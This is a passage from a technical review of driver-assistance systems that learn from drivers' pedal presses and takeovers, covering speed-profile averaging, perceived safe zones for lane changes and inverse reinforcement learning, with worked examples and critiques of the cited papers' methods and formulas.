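Here Δv is the speed the car had at the new starting point minus v₀, its speed when the driver pressed the pedal.

Next, the algorithm averages the processed driver speed with the factory speed:

v_new(d) = (v_factory(d) + v_processed(d)) / 2

It does this wherever the two differ, including the stretch after the press while the car is still returning to its planned speed, so four presses in a row become one correction. Finally, a Savitzky–Golay filter smooths the result by fitting a parabola to a short window around each point and keeping the parabola's value at that point. The smoothed curve becomes the plan for the next drive and replaces the factory profile in the next round of averaging.

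Unlike a pedal press, a lever adjustment specifies an exact change in speed. If a driver uses the lever to raise the set speed by 5 km/h, the algorithm therefore adopts the full 5 km/h. If the driver does this shortly after a new speed limit begins, the algorithm applies the change to the whole section with that limit.

As an invented example, suppose the factory function would slow the car from 20 to 16 m/s (72 to 58 km/h) between 50 and 125 metres along a road, but the driver wants to stay at 20 m/s. The driver presses the accelerator at 100 metres, when the car has slowed to 18 m/s, and releases it at 200 metres, when the car is back at 20 m/s.

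The press is 100 metres long, so its start moves back 50 metres, to the 50-metre mark. At about 20 m/s, the car covers those 50 metres in 2.5 seconds, which is within the limit. The car was driving at 20 m/s at the 50-metre mark and at 18 m/s when the driver pressed the pedal, so Δv is 2 m/s. The recorded speed rises from 18 to 20 m/s while the offset falls from 2 to 0 m/s, so their sum stays at 20 m/s.

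| Position | Factory speed | Recorded speed | Processed driver speed | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 100 m | 18 m/s | 18 m/s | 20 m/s | 19 m/s |
| 125 m | 16 m/s | 18.5 m/s | 20 m/s | 18 m/s |
| 150 m | 16 m/s | 19 m/s | 20 m/s | 18 m/s |
| 200 m | 16 m/s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 18 m/s |

The processed speed is exactly what this driver wanted, although the car never drove that way. The match is exact because the stretched press happens to begin where the car started to slow down. If the press had been only 40 metres long, its start would have moved back by 20 metres, and the algorithm would have left some of the unwanted braking in place.

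The amount of stretching depends on how long the driver pressed the pedal. At a steady speed, a one-second tap is stretched back by half a second, and a press of six seconds or more by the maximum of three seconds. This is hard to justify as an estimate of reaction time, because there is no obvious reason why people who press for longer should have reacted more slowly. However, the rule keeps a brief tap from changing the speed profile over much of the road, which may justify it. Schwager and colleagues chose the factor of 0.5 after looking through recordings from preliminary studies.

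### What averaging costs

In the example, the driver wanted 20 m/s but gets 18. If the driver uses the pedal to reach 20 m/s again on the next drive, the target rises to 19, and to 19.5 after another such correction. Each corrected drive halves the gap between the target and the speed the driver wants, from an initial 4 m/s to 2, 1 and then 0.5.

The gap between the car's target speed and the driver's preferred speed never closes completely, and the car learns only while the driver keeps correcting it. A driver who prefers 20 m/s but doesn't mind 19 will stop pressing the pedal when the target reaches 19 m/s, and the car will stay there. The learned speeds therefore tend to fall between the factory setting and what people want.

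Averaging works better if the driver overreacts. Suppose the driver wants to change the speed by x but presses until it has changed by k times x. The new target moves by half of that, which leaves a gap of

(1 − k/2) · x

A driver who doesn't overshoot (k = 1) still has half the gap left after one drive. One who changes the speed by twice as much as they want (k = 2) gets the right speed after one drive. At k = 3, the car overshoots by half the original gap, and the driver has to correct it in the opposite direction. If k were 4 every time, the speed would keep swinging back and forth.

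The right amount of averaging depends on k, and there is little evidence about k's value. Schwager and colleagues cite Expert Intervention Learning and Bi and colleagues for the claim that people overreact. But Expert Intervention Learning mentions over-correction only in connection with the original DAgger, where experts name actions for a moving car that doesn't respond to them, and Bi and colleagues discuss only delay. A driver who presses a real accelerator feels the car respond and can ease off, so k may well be close to 1. In that case, averaging mainly slows learning, though it also halves the effect of any mistaken lesson.

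Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, take the opposite approach and treat the driver's press as correct. They studied one driver overtaking on a French motorway. During overtaking, adaptive cruise control often accelerates too slowly after the car pulls out. The driver made one round trip using cruise control without touching the pedals, one without cruise control, and one using cruise control but pressing the accelerator whenever it was too slow.

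Xu and colleagues trained their software on 88 manual overtakes and 52 in which the driver pressed a pedal. It grouped the accelerations into three typical shapes, learned to predict the shape from the situation just before the overtake, and then adjusted it to fit. For situations from the trip without pedals, it predicted about the same total speed gain as in the driver's own presses, but with a lower peak and less jerk.

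They explain that the predicted acceleration starts earlier and therefore needs no late, hard push. If so, a model can learn from examples what the Porsche algorithm is meant to achieve by stretching. But the gentler acceleration could also be a side effect of training, because software trained to keep its average error small tends to flatten peaks. Xu and colleagues criticise earlier methods for this weakness. The comparison was also only between curves, and nobody judged the new acceleration from inside a car.

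### Forty-three drivers in a simulator

Schwager and colleagues tested their learning function with drivers in a moving-platform simulator. At least one earlier driving function, for following distance, also kept learning from its user's corrections, although they write that they could find none. *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that first learned each driver's habits from manual driving and then updated the preferred gap from takeovers. In simulator tests with people at the wheel, it reduced driver intervention by up to 62.8%. The newer study by Schwager and colleagues is more informative about satisfaction, because 43 people rated both the factory function and the learning one.

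The route was a winding 4.5 km country road, mostly with speed limits of 80 and 100 km/h, and took about three and a half minutes to drive. After two practice drives, each participant drove twice with the factory function, intervening whenever they liked, and a third time without intervening, then filled in the questionnaires. Next, they drove with the learning function, which was already trained on the second factory drive. They again drove twice with interventions and once without, and the function updated its speeds after each drive with interventions.

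| Measure | Factory function | Learning function |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed profile (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Time under any intervention | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Time under pedal interventions | 22.32% | 12.04% |
| Time under set-speed changes | 39.76% | 12.42% |

All five differences are statistically significant. Forty of the 43 participants rated the learned speeds higher than the factory ones. In general satisfaction, 34 rated the learning function higher, six rated the factory function higher, and three rated them equally. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.8 points for the gain in general satisfaction.

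Much of the fall from 54.68% to 22.97% comes from how the researchers counted set-speed changes. With the factory function, one click of the lever counts as an intervention for as long as the new speed applies, which may be most of a minute. The learning function automatically repeats the click from the previous drive, and the researchers counted only new clicks. This is fair because the driver has less to do, but a function that only remembered lever settings would have produced much of the same improvement.

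Pedal time, the better measure of the algorithm, fell by 46%, from about 47 to 25 seconds per drive. The study supports storing what a driver wants at each place, but it leaves the particular formulas largely untested. It didn't include a version that replayed the driver's speed unchanged, so it can't show whether the stretching and averaging helped.

The order of the drives is another weakness. Everybody drove the factory function first, because the learning function needed the interventions from those drives for training. By the time participants tried the learning function, they had driven the same road five times and may have become more comfortable with it. The researchers had also told them beforehand that the functions adjust to the driver in some way. The factory function did not adjust, so drivers who expected it to may have rated it lower.

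Schwager and colleagues reply that customers would also use the two versions in this order, and that varying it would have made the one-hour sessions much longer. A control group that drove the factory function in both halves would have shown how much of the gain came from practice, without lengthening the sessions.

The participants were also company employees, recruited from various departments and required to use driver assistance regularly. They were more varied than the 17 commuters, with 14 women and nine people over 50, but they may still have been inclined to like the newer system. Practice and goodwill probably don't explain the whole improvement, since 40 of 43 people preferred the learned speeds and interventions fell significantly after a single update, but they make its size less certain.

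The study also does not show whether drivers would eventually stop making corrections, because two drives are too few to tell. Participants were still intervening after two updates. One driver, whose speeds the researchers plotted, corrected most places only once but kept accelerating early at two increases in the speed limit. Averaging would produce repeated corrections like these where the driver wants a large change.

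### Unexplained speeds and accidental lessons

Participants described the learning function as more natural and human-like than the factory one. Their most common complaint was the lack of explanation for its behavior. The display could show a limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of a pedal press on an earlier drive, which looks to the driver just like a misread sign.

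Several people said this was their main reason for giving the factory function the higher general rating, even though they preferred the learned speeds. It probably helps explain why satisfaction with the speed profile rose by 1.08 points and general satisfaction by only 0.58. Participants suggested an icon or a short text in the instrument cluster, and Schwager and colleagues also recommend telling customers that the car learns from them.

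Averaging probably helps explain why drivers found it hard to remove accidental inputs from the speed profile. If a slip takes the car from 16 to 20 m/s, the function stores the average, 18. If the driver brakes back to 16 on the next drive, the target drops to 17, and after another correction it drops to 16.5. Each correction is also inconvenient, because braking switches the function off until the driver reactivates it, whereas it resumes by itself after the driver presses the accelerator.

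Schwager and colleagues recommend sorting interventions by cause and waiting for repeats. This would keep out most slips but slow the learning further. If each update required three corrected passes, the driver in the example, who wants 20 m/s and starts with 16, would have to press the accelerator on nine trips before the car came within 0.5 m/s of the preferred speed.

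## Estimating the zone where the driver does not take over

A stored speed helps only at the place where the driver corrected the car. During a lane change, the surrounding cars are in different positions each time, so the software can't tie a correction to a fixed place. It has to learn positions relative to traffic instead, such as how close the driver lets the car get to the one ahead before it changes lanes.

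*Accelerating the Evolution of Personalized Automated Lane Change through Lesson Learning* (Hu, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes a lane-change controller, tested with simulated drivers, that divides the positions the car could reach in the next few seconds into two zones. The driver is more likely than not to leave the system alone in the perceived safe zone, and to take over in the perceived unsafe zone. The controller estimates the boundary between them from past driving, and its planner may not cross it.

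### From takeovers to lateral limits

The software describes each position by six numbers. Three are the forward, sideways and straight-line distances to the car ahead, and the other three are the same distances to the neighbouring car in the target lane. Each recorded sample also has a label y, which is 1 if the system was driving and 0 if the human was.

The method, Gaussian discriminant analysis, fits a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to the samples with each label. The two curves have different means, μ₁ and μ₀, but share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the features spread and how they vary together. The software also needs a prior probability for each label, for which it uses the label's share of all samples. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a label at a new position x:

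p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

Since p(x) is the same for both labels, the software only has to compare p(x | 1) · p(1) with p(x | 0) · p(0). If the first is larger, the position is in the perceived safe zone. The shared covariance makes the boundary flat in the space of the six features, but on the road it can still curve around the other cars because two of the features are distances.

For each step of the planned trajectory, the software converts this boundary into two lateral limits. Among the boundary points on one side of the car, it picks the one nearest to the car along the road and uses that point's lateral position as a limit. It does the same on the other side. The planner then has to satisfy

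l_min ≤ l ≤ l_max

where l is the car's lateral position. Suppose that l is 0 in the centre of the old lane and 3.5 metres in the centre of the new one, and that the limits 40 metres ahead are 0.8 and 4.2 metres. By then the car must have started to move out, and it may overshoot the new lane's centre by at most 0.7 metres. The planner also has to finish at a given target position. If the safe zone doesn't include that target, no trajectory meets both conditions, and a real car would need a fallback such as postponing the lane change.

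Hu and colleagues at one point call the perceived unsafe zone the recommended driving zone. This must be a slip, because the planner has to stay inside the recommended zone, and they say the limits are meant to avoid the unsafe zone.

### The boundary for a single gap

The method is easier to follow with one feature, the gap to the car ahead. In an invented example, gaps without a takeover average 30 metres, gaps with a takeover average 18 metres, and both have a standard deviation σ of 6 metres. The boundary lies where the two products in the comparison are equal, so the logarithm of their ratio is zero:

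ln(p(1) / p(0)) + (μ₁ − μ₀) · (x − m) / σ² = 0

Here m is the midpoint between the two means. Solving for x gives the boundary:

x = m − σ² / (μ₁ − μ₀) · ln(p(1) / p(0))

With equal priors, the logarithm is zero and the boundary is the midpoint, 24 metres. If 90% of the samples have no takeover, the boundary moves to 24 − 3 · ln 9, or about 17.4 metres, so the 18-metre gap at which this driver typically took over counts as safe.

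The calculation is correct, but it minimises the total number of misclassified samples, which is the wrong objective. Of 1,000 samples, 900 without a takeover and 100 with one, a boundary at 24 metres misclassifies about 159 and a boundary at 17.4 metres about 70. The 17.4-metre boundary wrongly forbids 127 fewer acceptable gaps but misses 38 more unwanted ones. A driver will probably mind being given an unwanted gap much more than being denied an acceptable one.

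The more satisfied the driver is, the further the boundary moves. In *Resuming manual control or not?* (Varotto, Farah and colleagues, 2017), 23 BMW employees drove with adaptive cruise control on a motorway in Munich. The system was following another car in 23,568 one-second samples, and in 99.3% of these the driver did not take over in the next moment. Using that share as the prior would put the boundary in the example at about 9 metres. Hu and colleagues' takeover label covers all the time the human spends driving, so their share of takeover samples would be larger, but it would depend on how long people keep control after a takeover. Someone who hands control back quickly would therefore get a riskier car than someone with the same objections who drives on for a minute.

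One remedy is to give each error a cost. If c₀ is the cost of treating an unwanted gap as safe and c₁ the cost of forbidding an acceptable one, the logarithm in the boundary formula becomes

ln(p(1) · c₁ / (p(0) · c₀))

Weighting the first error nine times as heavily as the second cancels the 90% prior and returns the boundary to 24 metres.

| Rule | Boundary | Takeover gaps classed as safe | Acceptable gaps classed as unsafe |
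|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priors | 24.0 m | 16% | 16% |
| 90% prior | 17.4 m | 54% | 2% |
| 90% prior, missed takeover 9 times as costly | 24.0 m | 16% | 16% |
| 90% prior, missed takeover 20 times as costly | 26.4 m | 8% | 27% |

Engineers could also fix the share of takeovers that the car should anticipate. To cover 95% of them, the boundary would have to be at 27.9 metres, which rules out 36% of the gaps the driver accepted. Because the accepted gaps overlap with those that led to takeovers, moving the boundary reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both kinds requires features that separate the two groups better.

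### Errors in the printed formulas

The published formula for the shared covariance makes the problem worse. The standard pooled formula measures each sample from the mean of its own class:

Σ = (1/N) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ_yᵢ)(xᵢ − μ_yᵢ)ᵀ

Hu and colleagues' formula measures every sample from both means and takes a weighted average of the results. A takeover sample then contributes its distance from the mean of the other class as well, which inflates the spread. With one feature, the printed formula works out as

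σ² + 2 · p(1) · p(0) · (μ₁ − μ₀)²

In the example with the 90% prior, this mistake raises the variance from 36 to about 62 and moves the boundary from 17.4 to 12.7 metres. About 81% of the takeover gaps would then count as safe. With equal priors the mistake would not move the boundary, because the variance multiplies the logarithm of the ratio of the priors, which is then zero.

The printed formula also has the transpose in the wrong place, so it produces a single number instead of a matrix. The formula for μ₀ sums over the samples with label 1 instead of those with label 0. In the example, this would make the average takeover gap 270 metres. The simulated controller could hardly have worked with that value, so at least some of these errors are probably only in the text. Anyone who builds the method from the paper should use the pooled formula and replace yᵢ with 1 − yᵢ in the formula for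 μ₀.

### Labels that point the wrong way

The labels are a more serious problem. As Hu and colleagues describe it, every position the human drives through counts as a takeover sample, even though the driver chose it. Suppose the system follows at 40 metres, and the driver finds this too far, takes over, closes up to 20 metres and stays there. The samples at 40 metres are then labelled "not taken over" and those at 20 metres "taken over". The classifier therefore classifies short gaps as unsafe, and the system keeps the car further back, which is the opposite of what the driver wanted.

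The method also fails when the driver wants a larger gap. If the system follows at 15 metres and the driver takes over and drops back to 30, the 15-metre gap that caused the takeover counts as accepted. In Hu and colleagues' simulations the car did come to match its drivers, so their software may label the samples differently from the description. It is safer to mark the last moments before the takeover as unwanted and treat the driver's own positions as acceptable, much as Expert Intervention Learning does.

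Even with correct labels, a single bell curve fits takeovers poorly if drivers take over for opposite reasons. *Modelling decisions of control transitions and target speed regulations* (Varotto, Farah and colleagues, 2018) assumes that drivers take over when the risk they feel leaves an acceptable range, and that the limits of this range differ between people and shift over time for the same person. Drivers may therefore take over because the risk feels too high or too low. If a driver brakes at gaps of around 15 metres and accelerates at gaps of around 45, the takeover gaps average 30 metres, the same as the accepted gaps, so the method finds no boundary.

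Giving each class its own covariance would help, and would turn the method into quadratic discriminant analysis. With a standard deviation of 15 metres for the takeovers, 6 metres for the rest and equal priors, the safe zone would run from about 21 to 39 metres. Whether the driver presses the brake or the accelerator also shows which end of the range the car has passed. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) takes this approach for robots, using the direction of human corrections to update a safety constraint during operation.

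The six features cannot follow a joint Gaussian distribution, because the two offsets determine each distance. The distances also add little information. For example, a car 30 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side is 30.2 metres away in a straight line. When features are this similar, small errors in the data can shift the estimated boundary a lot.

### Speed and unavoidable takeovers

None of the six features is a speed. In Varotto and colleagues' motorway data, 80% of the takeovers by brake or off switch occurred while the car was closing in on the one ahead. The gap was larger on average in these cases than when the driver did not take over. A classifier trained on these gaps alone would classify short gaps as safer than long ones.

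A zone defined by position can also include places from which the car can't avoid leaving it. Suppose the boundary is at 24 metres and the car is 25 metres behind another, closing at 5 m/s. To stay outside 24 metres, it would have to brake at 12.5 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can manage. The car is still in the perceived safe zone, but it can't avoid a takeover. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out more generally in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that an action may not prompt an intervention itself but still lead to situations where one is unavoidable.

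Reachability analysis starts from the positions a robot must never occupy, such as those inside an obstacle, and works backwards to find every state from which the robot isn't guaranteed to avoid them. A state includes the robot's position, its direction of travel and, if it varies, its speed. The remaining states form the safe set. For each state, V is the smallest margin to the obstacle if the robot steers away as well as it can, so V is negative where safety can't be guaranteed.

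*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) used this to infer what a human supervisor considers safe. The paper assumes that people do a similar calculation in their heads, but with a mistaken idea of how the robot moves. Someone who thinks the robot turns more slowly than it does will expect it to swerve earlier, and will step in sooner when it doesn't.

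The estimate takes three steps:

1. Calculate V for a series of imaginary robots with different turning rates.
2. For each of them, look up V at every point where the person intervened, and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ.
3. Choose the imaginary robot for which these values vary least, because it gives the recorded interventions the highest likelihood.

The person's safe set then consists of all states where V is at least μ. Unlike Gaussian discriminant analysis, this method uses only the states where the person intervened, so long periods of driving without intervention can't move the boundary outwards.

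In the experiment, twelve people first watched a simulated robot drive towards an obstacle and chose when to step in. Then they supervised teams of robots that each overlooked an obstacle one time in five, and had to remove the obstacles the robots missed. When the robots swerved only as late as was physically safe, people needlessly removed an average of 12.54 detected obstacles per trial. When the robots used the person's own safe set, the average fell to 7.31, a statistically significant difference.

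However, a standard safe set that doubled the size of every obstacle brought the number down to 4.68. This was not statistically significantly different from the learned set's result, and people didn't prefer one set to the other. The experiment therefore supports larger margins more than personalized ones. Participants also watched the robots from above on a screen, so the experiment couldn't test how comfortable a passenger would feel.

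McPherson and colleagues' learned set has the same defect as the boundary at 17.4 metres. Its edge is at the average intervention value, so half of the 440 recorded interventions lie inside the set that the robots treat as safe. McPherson and colleagues suggest raising the limit to μ + 2σ, which would exclude more than 97% of the interventions. In the example with gaps, the same change would move the boundary to 30 metres, two standard deviations above the average takeover gap, and would rule out half of the gaps the driver accepts.

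*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) also estimates a zone, called the permitted set. The method trains several neural networks and uses how much they disagree as a measure of doubt. It records the doubt at each intervention and uses the average of the last quarter of these values as a threshold. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times higher when the car started in situations where the doubt was above the threshold than when it started below it.

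This zone shows where the learner lacks experience. A factory controller can follow at a distance it has handled many times, with no uncertainty, and still be too close for the driver.

### Places the car has never been

Gaussian discriminant analysis extrapolates to positions where it has no data. In the one-feature example, it classifies a 200-metre gap as safe with near certainty, because that gap is even further from the takeovers than the accepted gaps are. That may be reasonable for gaps, but not for lateral positions, where moving away from one car means approaching another or the edge of the road.

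Other methods treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous. In one experiment from *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), the expert passed close to an obstacle in every recording. The learned constraint correctly marked the obstacle as forbidden, but it also forbade the open space further away, where the expert had never been. A lane-change system that worked like this would block many harmless manoeuvres.

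In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) estimate a suspected unsafe region without using bell curves. A person watches a robot and stops it when its behaviour looks unsafe. For each stop, the software measures the distance to the most similar other stop. It sorts these distances and picks one of them as a radius r. The suspected unsafe region is every state within r of a recorded stop.

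For N stops, the radius is the k-th smallest distance, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up and ε is the share of future stops the user is willing to miss. A new stop then falls inside the region with a probability of at least 1 − ε, however the data are distributed, if it comes from the same conditions as the old ones.

Suppose a driver took over at gaps of 12, 15, 16, 19 and 24 metres. The distances to the nearest other takeover are 3, 1, 1, 3 and 5 metres. To catch at least two-thirds of future takeovers, the software needs the fourth smallest distance, 3 metres, so the suspected region runs from 9 to 27 metres. A gap of 5 metres is outside it because the driver never let the car get that close. Feldman and colleagues also have a version that uses recorded safe states and gives fewer false alarms, but it too lacks data on gaps that never occurred.

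Their experiments also bear on Hu and colleagues' use of the zone as a limit for the planner. In a simulation, a flying robot collided with obstacles it didn't know about in 52% of its flights. Planning around the suspected region lowered this to 32%, and the remaining collisions were concentrated near the corners of the obstacles. The constraint had sent the robot to places where nobody had yet stopped it, so the region no longer covered its errors. Collisions fell to 14% when the robot instead used the region as a warning and switched to following a recorded safe flight whenever its plan entered the region.

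Hu and colleagues' system partly protects against this by estimating the zone again after each takeover. But the driver still has to experience the new problem before the car can learn about it.

### Perceived and physical safety

A perceived safe zone is a prediction of where the driver won't take over, so a position inside it can still be dangerous. Perceived and actual safety do overlap, however. In *InterScenes*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,190 encounters with other road users from a production car with assisted driving switched on, mostly in Shanghai's rush hour. About 6% of these involved a takeover. The median minimum time to collision was 0.97 seconds in encounters with takeovers, compared with 2.99 seconds in the others, and the median minimum clearance was 1.4 metres, compared with 2.4 metres. Each recording continued for 12 seconds after the takeover, so some of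 the closest moments may have come while the human was driving.

But some takeovers happened when there was still plenty of room. In one case, the safety driver said in an interview that they took over because of how they expected the situation to develop. A system that used only the measured margins could not account for that takeover.

Lane changes are especially hard to judge by a single physical measure. According to *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023), models based on time to collision and time gap capture interaction in only one dimension and have been validated mainly for car following. *Implementation of Road Safety Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compared objective measures with what drivers accept when they change lanes after overtaking on a motorway. The two differed significantly, depending on the manoeuvre and where the driver was.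 The study assumed that people change lanes only when they feel safe, so it would have missed drivers who felt rushed.

The mismatch is more dangerous when a driver feels safe but isn't. At 45 mph (72 km/h), one of the speeds in Hu and colleagues' simulations, a car covers a gap of 17.4 metres in less than 0.9 seconds. A driver who never takes over at that gap may be used to tailgating or may be looking elsewhere, and in both cases the learned zone grows to include the gap.

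The planner therefore needs a separate physical limit that takeovers can't change. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) describes a similar separation in the reverse case, where a machine corrects a human operator through the controls. The geometry of the surroundings determines the safety constraint, while settings learned from the operator determine how early and how strongly the operator feels the correction.

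For a car following another, the two limits combine in a simple way:

smallest allowed gap = max(physical limit, perceived limit)

If the physical limit is 20 metres and the driver starts to object at 26, the car keeps at least 26 metres. If the driver would tolerate 17.4 metres, the car still keeps at least 20. The physical limit has to grow with speed and closing speed, so the fixed 20 metres in this example is a simplification.

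## Correcting the reward function of a lane-change planner

A perceived safe zone rules out positions where the driver would probably take over, but the planner still has to choose among the others. Suppose that at one point in a lane change the factory reward is highest 0.5 metres from the centre of the old lane, while the zone runs from 0.8 to 4.2 metres. The planner will put the car at 0.8 metres, on the edge of the zone, where the driver has an estimated 50% chance of taking over.

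Hu and colleagues therefore change the reward as well. After each takeover, their software constructs a trajectory that the driver would supposedly have liked, adjusts the reward weights so that this trajectory scores better than the one the car drove, and plans again.

### Ten features and no acceleration

The planner tracks the car's position s along the road, speed v, lateral position l and heading φ. It controls the acceleration and the angle δ of the front wheels. The reward has ten features.

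| Features | What their weights can express |
|---|---|
| l² and l | A preferred lateral position |
| φ² and φ | A preferred heading |
| δ² | How much steering is acceptable |
| lδ, φδ and sδ | How steering should depend on position and heading |
| Distances to the car ahead and to the neighbouring car in the target lane | How much room to leave |

The reward includes both squared and unsquared features so that the weights can change where it is highest. With weights of −1 for l² and 7 for l, the reward is −l² + 7l, which is highest at l = 3.5 metres, the centre of the new lane. Changing the 7 to a 5 moves this maximum to l = 2.5 metres.

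Each feature has a separate weight at every step of the plan, so with ten features, a 50-step plan would have 500 weights. The reward can then describe a complete path across the road, which makes it easy to fit one lane change, but there is less reason to expect the weights to suit the next one. Ten weights shared by all the steps would have to reflect the driver's preferences more generally.

None of the features measures speed or acceleration, and separate decision-making software sets the final position and speed that the car must reach. If a driver takes over because the car accelerates too hard, the weights can reflect this only indirectly, through the distances to other cars.

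### A trajectory nobody drove

The driver's own path after the takeover might seem the obvious model to copy. But it starts late, from a position the driver didn't choose. Hu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to observe the desired trajectory directly, so their software constructs one, which they call the expert trajectory. With R for reward, so that higher is better, it is the trajectory that maximises

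R_expert = R_old − q · Σᵢ (lᵢ − mᵢ)²

Here lᵢ is the car's lateral position at step i, mᵢ is the centre of the estimated zone at that step (halfway between the two lateral limits), and q sets how strongly the centre attracts the car.

The result is a compromise between the old reward and the centre of the zone. Suppose the old reward at one step is −(l − 1.5)² and the zone runs from 0.8 to 4.2 metres, so its centre is at 2.5. If nothing else matters, the expert's position is

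l = (1.5 + 2.5q) / (1 + q)

With q = 1 the expert drives at 2.0 metres, and with q = 3 at 2.25 metres. So how far one takeover moves the car depends on q, which the engineers choose. Hu and colleagues don't give their value for it.

The centre is also a questionable target because the zone describes what the driver tolerates. Someone who tolerates everything from 0.8 to 4.2 metres may still like 3.5 best. The centre can become a worse guess as the driver becomes more tolerant. If a relaxed driver accepts any position from −0.7 to 4.2 metres, the centre is at 1.75 metres, on the line between the two lanes. The car still has to finish in the new lane, but the penalty encourages it to stay on the line until then.

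### How the weights change

The next step is a form of inverse reinforcement learning called apprenticeship learning. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that an expert is trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features, whose weights the learner doesn't know. It shows that the learner can do about as well as the expert without finding those weights. The learner only has to match the expert's features, averaged over many drives. If its averages are within a distance ε of the expert's, its average reward is within ε of the expert's for any weights whose squares sum to at most one.

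The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It then repeatedly finds the reward weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the set. It stops when the margin is small enough.

Abbeel and Ng tried this on a simulated motorway, with two minutes of demonstration for each of five driving styles. In one style, the demonstrator avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, spending 60% of the time there, and the learned policy did the same. In another, the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible and was in collision 12% of the time, compared with 13% for the learned policy.

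Hu and colleagues reduce the search to a single comparison, between the expert trajectory and the one the car has just driven. With f for the list of features, the new weights are those of length one or less that maximise

w · (f_expert − f_driven)

The solution is the difference between the two lists, scaled to length one:

w_new = (f_expert − f_driven) / ‖f_expert − f_driven‖

The planner then looks for the trajectory inside the zone with the highest value of w_new · f.

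In an invented example with two features, the first is the clearance to the neighbouring car and the second is the amount of steering, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The car drove a trajectory with features (0.2, 0.9), and the expert trajectory has (0.5, 0.5). The difference is (0.3, −0.4), and dividing it by its length, 0.5, gives the new weights (0.6, −0.8). More clearance now raises the reward and more steering lowers it. The driven trajectory scores −0.60 and the expert trajectory −0.10.

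These weights specify which way each feature should change, but not how far. If the planner can find a trajectory with features (0.8, 0.2), it will prefer that one, because its score is 0.32. The car then keeps more clearance and steers less than the expert did. The limits of the zone may prevent this. If they don't, the driver has to take over again.

Abbeel and Ng's full algorithm would add the new trajectory to its list and search again, but its guarantee allows a policy that tosses a coin before each lane change to choose between (0.2, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.2). This policy has average features of (0.5, 0.55), very close to the expert's, but half of its lane changes would be just like the one the driver rejected. Abbeel and Ng also suggest that a designer inspect the policies and pick one, as they did in the motorway experiment, but a car that learns by itself on the road has no designer to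 do this.

### Signs and other traps in the formulas

Hu and colleagues' paper treats the weighted sum of features as a cost in the planner, which minimises it, but as a reward in the correction step, which chooses weights that give the expert trajectory the higher sum. If a programmer passed the weights (0.6, −0.8) to the planner unchanged, the planner would choose the trajectory with a sum of −0.60 over the one with −0.10, and the driver had just rejected the former. The programmer must either reverse the signs of the weights before passing them to the planner or make the planner maximise the sum.

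The printed update also doesn't limit the length of the weight vector. Doubling the weights doubles the expert's lead in reward, so without Abbeel and Ng's limit, no set of weights is best. Less seriously, the equations of motion and the cost list speed and lateral position in different orders. The simulated car learned, so the software probably avoids at least some of these errors.

### Many explanations for one takeover

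The weights (0.6, −0.8) are only one explanation of the takeover in the example. Any weights that give the expert trajectory a higher score than the driven one explain it equally well, and half of all weight directions meet this condition, regardless of the number of features. The table compares four weight vectors of length one by applying each to a later choice between trajectory A, with features (0.9, 0.8), and trajectory B, with features (0.3, 0.1).

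| Weights (clearance, steering) | Driven | Expert | A | B | Later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.8) | −0.60 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | B |
| (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | A |
| (0, −1) | −0.90 | −0.50 | −0.80 | −0.10 | B |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 1.09 | 0.32 | A |

The driver may have wanted more clearance, less steering or both. The weights in the last row would even mean that the driver likes hard steering but gave some up for clearance. The update uses (0.6, −0.8) because these weights give the expert the largest lead. That rule is convenient, but it doesn't show what the driver wanted.

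Some of the ambiguity would arise in any task, not just driving. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it can explain anything a driver does. Fixing the length of the weight vector at one excludes all-zero weights but still leaves half of the directions possible.

More observations of a driver in the same task won't settle which reward the driver has. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), behaviour in a single task always fits infinitely many rewards. Two rewards produce the same best behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant, so different tasks can separate rewards that look the same in one. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that if a decision-maker usually, but not always, takes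 the better option, observing them in sufficiently different environments is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Their analysis assumes a known policy, which is far more than a few takeovers reveal, but it suggests that the car can learn more from a takeover in unfamiliar traffic than from another one in the usual queue.

Suppose the same driver takes over again in lighter traffic. The car's trajectory has features (0.3, 0.2) and the expert trajectory has (0.4, 0.4), with more clearance and more steering. The weights (0.6, −0.8) and (0, −1) don't fit this takeover, but (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28) do. The range of directions that fit both takeovers is about 63 degrees wide, down from 180 after the first. The driver now seems to have cared about clearance all along.

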